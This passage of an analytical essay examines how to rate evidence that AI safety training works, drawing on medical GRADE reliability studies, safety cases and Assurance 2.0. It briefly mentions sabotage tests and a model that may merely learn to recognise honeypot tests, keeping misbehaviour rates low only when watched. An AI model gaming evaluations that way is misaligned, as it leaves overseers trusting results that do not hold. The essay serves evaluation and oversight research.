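Organisations that could do most of this work already exist. The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests of a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5, published in 2026, show that a government body can get early access and run its own scenarios. Most of the researchers who built the new agentic scenarios that summer worked outside Anthropic. Developers can also test ideas from elsewhere, as OpenAI did in March 2026 with other researchers' documents about well-behaved AI.

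Independent evaluators are harder to find than technically skilled ones. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), eight experts graded eight AI companies on evidence collected up to 8 November 2025. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it is not neutral either. The institute found that more companies were having outsiders evaluate their models, but called these reviews "far from independent". It advised Anthropic to involve evaluators who are credibly independent and free to publish, and Google DeepMind to ensure that outside evaluators are not selectively chosen and paid. Anthropic had the best overall grade, C+. The Chinese company Z.ai did much worse overall but received credit for letting outside evaluators publish their safety results uncensored.

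These conditions affect how many levels an outside test can restore. If the developer chooses the evaluator, pays for the work and can block publication, the outside tests may still be better than the developer's own, but reviewers would have to suspect missing results. Giving the evaluator a right to publish removes that problem, even if the developer pays.

The Future of Life Institute also found that companies' practices fell short of emerging standards such as the EU's AI Code of Practice, including on independent oversight. Mandatory outside testing would help with access and publication, but it would not raise any of the three ratings unless it also covered the copy without the safety training. Developers would have to keep that copy and give evaluators access to it under controlled conditions, since it is easier to misuse.

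## How reliable GRADE ratings are, and other ways to state confidence

The ratings (moderate for the narrow claim, very low for the other two) are of little use if a second reviewer would have chosen different levels, or if highly rated results fail as often as poorly rated ones. Researchers have tested GRADE on both points in medicine.

### Do raters agree?

In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 25 people to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes. Ten were students of health research methods and 15 were members of the GRADE Working Group. After two training exercises, each person recorded an overall impression of the evidence and then rated it using GRADE.

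When they judged by intuition, GRADE's own members agreed no better than students. The reliability of two raters' impressions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for the members and 0.31 for the students. With GRADE, the figures rose to 0.72 and 0.66. They also rose as the researchers included more raters, which suggests that they describe the reliability of the raters' average. If so, the reliability of one person's GRADE rating is only about 0.5 by the standard formula. Letting pairs discuss the evidence and agree on a rating did not improve reliability.

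Guyatt and other developers of GRADE were among the researchers. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, got worse results when four experienced reviewers applied the system to three reviews from their own research centre. Two people rated each outcome independently. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

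A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Where one rater gave every outcome the same verdict, the researchers reported simple percentages instead:

| Domain | Infants with bronchiolitis | Shoulder tendon tears | Pain from hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% agreed | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% agreed | 100% agreed | 100% agreed |
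| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall rating | 0.44 | 58% agreed | 0.18 |

The raters found consistency fairly easy to judge because they relied heavily on I². For precision, they had to decide what size of effect would matter to patients and how much data was sufficient. They also disagreed about the bottom of the scale, as some thought even one study was enough for a rating of low.

Risk of bias and precision are also the domains that decide the narrow claim's rating. One reviewer might accept one or two training runs as enough data, while another might not. When only one study exists, reviewers have nothing to compare for consistency, the domain with the highest kappa in all three reviews. Agreement about a single developer's evidence would therefore probably be lower than in medicine, at least until reviewers share rules on what to count.

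Agreement also varies in everyday use. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, one reviewer worked with three colleagues in turn, and the kappas for their GRADE ratings were 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes a program that rates evidence by fixed rules. It matched human raters on 63.2% of the ratings in 115 Cochrane reviews, with a kappa of 0.44. By the formula above, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement. The program was 97% accurate on imprecision, which it judged by counting participants, but only 73% accurate on risk of bias. Its developers advise against full automation. In training experiments, counting also requires judgment, because reviewers must first decide whether to count prompts or training runs.

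### Do highly rated results hold up?

Raters can agree and still be wrong. In medicine, researchers usually check ratings by seeing whether highly rated estimates change less than lower-rated ones after new trials.

In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) started with 37 Cochrane reports containing outcomes with a high rating. They recreated earlier stages of the evidence by including only trials published up to a certain point, which produced 160 partial bodies of evidence. Reviewers at seven academic centres rated these, and the researchers checked whether each estimate held as they added later trials.

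In a survey, 208 experts expected at least 86% of high-rated estimates to remain stable, but only 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of "stable". The experts expected no more than a third of the lowest-rated estimates to remain stable, but 54% did on the strictest definition. The C index, which is the probability that the ratings rank a stable estimate above an unstable one, was between 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

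This result may be too pessimistic about GRADE. The reviewers used an American variant of the system and gave only 17 high ratings. The sample also included only evidence that eventually reached a high rating, which left out topics where the evidence stayed poor. Early results on those topics may have held up less often.

Later studies compared Cochrane reviews with their own updates. Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, found that low and very low ratings had about twice the odds of changing as moderate and high ratings. No review fell from high or moderate to very low. But a rating can change without the result changing, since new trials can raise a rating simply by adding data. The researchers found no systematic difference in effect size between upgraded and downgraded evidence, though only 33 reviews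 were upgraded and 16 downgraded.

*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) looked at the results themselves in 150 reviews. The last column gives the share of reviews in which the effect kept the same direction and the same statistical significance after the update:

| Original rating | Reviews | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
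| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-certainty evidence was clearly more stable than the rest, but the other three levels were hard to tell apart. This may be because many poorly rated estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero effect, and they count as unchanged if new trials leave them just as imprecise.

High ratings are also uncommon. *A methodologic survey on use of the GRADE approach in evidence syntheses*, which covered urology and nephrology journals, found that reviewers rated 10.4% of 811 outcomes high. None of the three claims about difficult advice has a high rating. Going by the 2024 figures, the difference between moderate for the narrow claim and very low for the middle claim is a poor guide to which result is more likely to hold up against new data.

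The number of limitations predicted the stability of results better than the GRADE level did. Results stayed the same in 93% of reviews with no limitations, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. This supports printing the verdict on each domain next to the level.

Stability across studies is a weaker test of a result when one developer produces all the data, because new studies test the result only if they don't share the old studies' flaws. Anthropic could rerun its honeypots every month and find a misbehaviour rate of about 1% each time, even if the model had only learned to recognise the honeypots.

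### Criticisms and replies

Some critics think GRADE's problems lie in its design. Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018), in *Going from evidence to recommendations*, call the levels "functionally vague" because GRADE does not specify which level is high enough to justify recommending a treatment. They also call the deductions arbitrary. A trial loses one level if its blinding is inadequate and one level if its sponsor may have hidden results, but nobody has shown that these problems are equally serious. The same objection applies to the middle claim about difficult advice, which lost one level for possible unpublished failures and another for an outcome that mixes serious acts with minor ones.

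In *The evolution of GRADE (part 3)*, Mercuri and Gafni (2018) searched the recent GRADE literature for a theoretical or empirical justification of the whole framework and found none. They recommend less enthusiasm for GRADE until the Working Group provides one.

GRADE may also give weak trials too much credit. Mercuri and colleagues object that a randomised trial with very serious flaws can still be rated low certainty, the same as a good observational study. In *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a reader responding to the Core GRADE series in the *BMJ* complains that people use GRADE to make flawed trials look credible. The main example, breast cancer screening, is weak support because the reader concedes that GRADE is not formally applied there. But the risk still applies to AI if comparisons between copies of one checkpoint start at high certainty. A badly run comparison that lost only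 two levels would end at low, and the developer could then write that its training "may" work.

Mercuri and Baigrie (2018), in *What confidence should we have in GRADE?*, argue that confidence should depend on all the available evidence and on what was plausible beforehand. They use Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

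In an invented example, a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a training method generalises. A near-perfect honeypot score has a 90% chance of appearing if the method generalises and an 80% chance if it does not, because training close to the test can produce the same score. After seeing the score, the reviewer should believe:

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

If a good result on an unfamiliar test has a 70% chance of appearing when the fine-tuning generalises and a 30% chance when it does not, that result would raise a reviewer's probability that it generalises from 50% to 70%. A high score on a test that almost any training can pass would barely change the probability, because the score is likely either way. However, somebody has to choose the percentages, and a developer could choose flattering ones.

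GRADE's developers have accepted part of the criticism. In *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*, Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues (2017) conceded that GRADE had no coherent conceptual basis for rating certainty in a single estimate, and introduced the current definition, based on thresholds and ranges. For example, the heart drug ticagrelor may prevent one death a year among 100 patients who have had a heart attack. A rich country might fund it for an even smaller benefit, while a poor country might require a benefit ten times as large. The same trials could then give high certainty that the benefit is large enough to justify funding in the rich country, but low certainty in the poor one.

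The new definition explains what the levels mean, but not why each flaw should lower the rating by one level. Mercuri and Gafni knew of this change when they wrote their critique and thought it did little to justify the system.

GRADE's developers agree with their critics that rating evidence is subjective. They say so in a passage that Mercuri and Baigrie quote, and add that GRADE does not replace judgment. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* gives the usual defence, that a systematic and transparent method lets others examine and dispute each judgment.

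Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, takes the same view of software that rates evidence. Guyatt's group is building such a tool and has found that a person must still specify many things, including the question, the source of the baseline risk, the threshold and how much high-risk evidence is too much. The tool's output will also have to include reasons for its key decisions so that a person can check them.

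This argument is a good defence of writing down reasons, but a weaker one of the four levels. The study by Mustafa and colleagues supports writing down reasons, since raters agreed with each other much more when they used GRADE. Transparency also has limits when a developer owns the evidence, because reviewers can show their own reasoning but not the developer's training logs.

### Many studies of a stable treatment

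GRADE also depends on conditions that AI research rarely meets. The GRADE Working Group requires evidence tables to be based on systematic reviews, which usually have several studies to combine. The meta-analyses that Djulbegovic and colleagues examined had ten trials on average, while the main comparison for difficult advice comes from one report on one model.

A medical treatment also tends to stay the same while researchers study it. A tablet tested in 2010 normally contains the same drug in 2020, so evidence from successive trials can accumulate. But AI developers replace their models and training recipes so quickly that a second study may test something different from the first.

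*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes related problems for companies that build products on someone else's model. The supplier may change the model without notice, and developers discover many of its abilities only after training. There is often no agreed standard of correct behaviour, so evaluators can say only that a system is no worse than what it replaces.

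A reviewer could still run a systematic search and report that it found one study. The rating would be valid, but the reviewer would spend most of the effort deciding what that study implies about other models and situations. Under GRADE, reviewers account for this step by lowering the rating for indirectness. Engineers have a method that sets out this reasoning in full.

### How a safety case works

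A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and aerospace, carmaking and other industries have since adopted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

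A common format consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument is an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. The writer divides the main claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published example of a safety case about cyberattacks. The example's main claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The two smaller claims that support it are that the system would not make people who carry out conventional attacks more effective, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. This is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system cannot do the harm. Other safety cases are based on the developer's ability to control a system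 that could do harm, or on reasons to trust the system not to do it.

### Probabilities and doubts in Assurance 2.0

Barrett and colleagues ask how confident a decision-maker should be in a safety case, since even a well-organised argument can be wrong. They use Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Its users check that the main claim follows logically from the smaller ones, weigh the evidence, and look for defeaters, specific reasons the argument might fail. Users can also give each component a probability and combine these into an overall figure.

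There are two ways to combine them. One multiplies the probabilities, assuming that the components are independent. The other, called the sum of doubts, adds up the chances that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from 1. Barrett and colleagues tried both on a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed this much confidence in each component:

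- by multiplication, 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993
- by the sum of doubts, 1 − 0.05 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.993

Multiplication and the sum of doubts both require 99.3% confidence in each component, which the researchers think would be very hard to achieve, especially for judgments about the future. With 90% confidence in each component, overall confidence is only 48% by multiplication and 30% by the sum of doubts. A complete safety case would have many more components. The researchers suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help, because the others could still support the claim if one failed.

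The individual probabilities are also hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates over several rounds, with language models as the experts. They say this makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel of models could repeat the same mistake every time.

They recommend finding defeaters by bringing in people from outside the company whose explicit job is to look for flaws. The developer then prioritises the doubts by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. A doubt can lead the developer to change the system as well as the argument.

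### Criticism of AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model, and the argument is often that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not merely because test flights do not crash.

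They also find faults in particular arguments. In one cyber safety case, no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Barrett and colleagues use an example that contains the same claim. Assigning a precise probability to such a claim would hide the missing argument.

Their broader worry is "paper safety", where a safety case merely justifies a decision the company has already made. The risk is serious when the developer writes the case, and outside challengers reduce it only if they can see the evidence and the company has to answer them. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check each case and that a registry store the approved versions.

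### One claim through both methods

The middle claim is that training on difficult advice reduces seriously harmful acts by similar Claude models in unfamiliar simulated work. The adapted rules rate it very low, and reviewers would have to withdraw two of its four deductions to raise it to low. A safety case would normally be about a whole system rather than a training method, but this claim could form part of one. In the following sketch, the steps and probabilities are invented:

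| Step in the argument | Main doubt | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The training improved the model's score on the automated assessment | The Claude grader may have preferred the style of the answers | 0.9 |
| A better average score means fewer seriously harmful acts | The score mixes serious acts with minor ones | 0.7 |
| Other Claude models of similar size would respond the same way | Nobody has reported the comparison on a second model | 0.7 |
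| The assessment represents unfamiliar simulated work | It covers a finite list of failures | 0.8 |

Multiplying the four gives about 35%, and the sum of doubts gives 10%. These figures describe confidence in the argument, and the claim could still be true for another reason even if a step failed.

The sketch shows which changes to the evidence would help most. If Anthropic published the number of audits that ended in a seriously harmful act, and that number also fell, confidence in the second step might rise from 0.7 to 0.95, which would raise the overall figure from 35% to 48%. Repeating the comparison on a second model could help just as much but would require more training. Having another company's model regrade the transcripts might raise the first step to 0.99, which would raise the overall figure to only 39%. GRADE deducts one level for each of these problems, so its rating doesn't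 show which ones matter more.

However, the sketch leaves out publication bias. A developer writing its own safety case could easily do the same, whereas GRADE requires reviewers to consider it every time. Leaving out a weak step also makes a safety case look stronger. Without the second step, the product would be 50% instead of 35%, even though the evidence is the same.

GRADE and Assurance 2.0 could therefore be used together. Outside challengers could treat GRADE's five domains as a compulsory list of possible defeaters, and the developer would have to answer each one in its safety case or admit that it cannot. This combination is a proposal and not part of either method.
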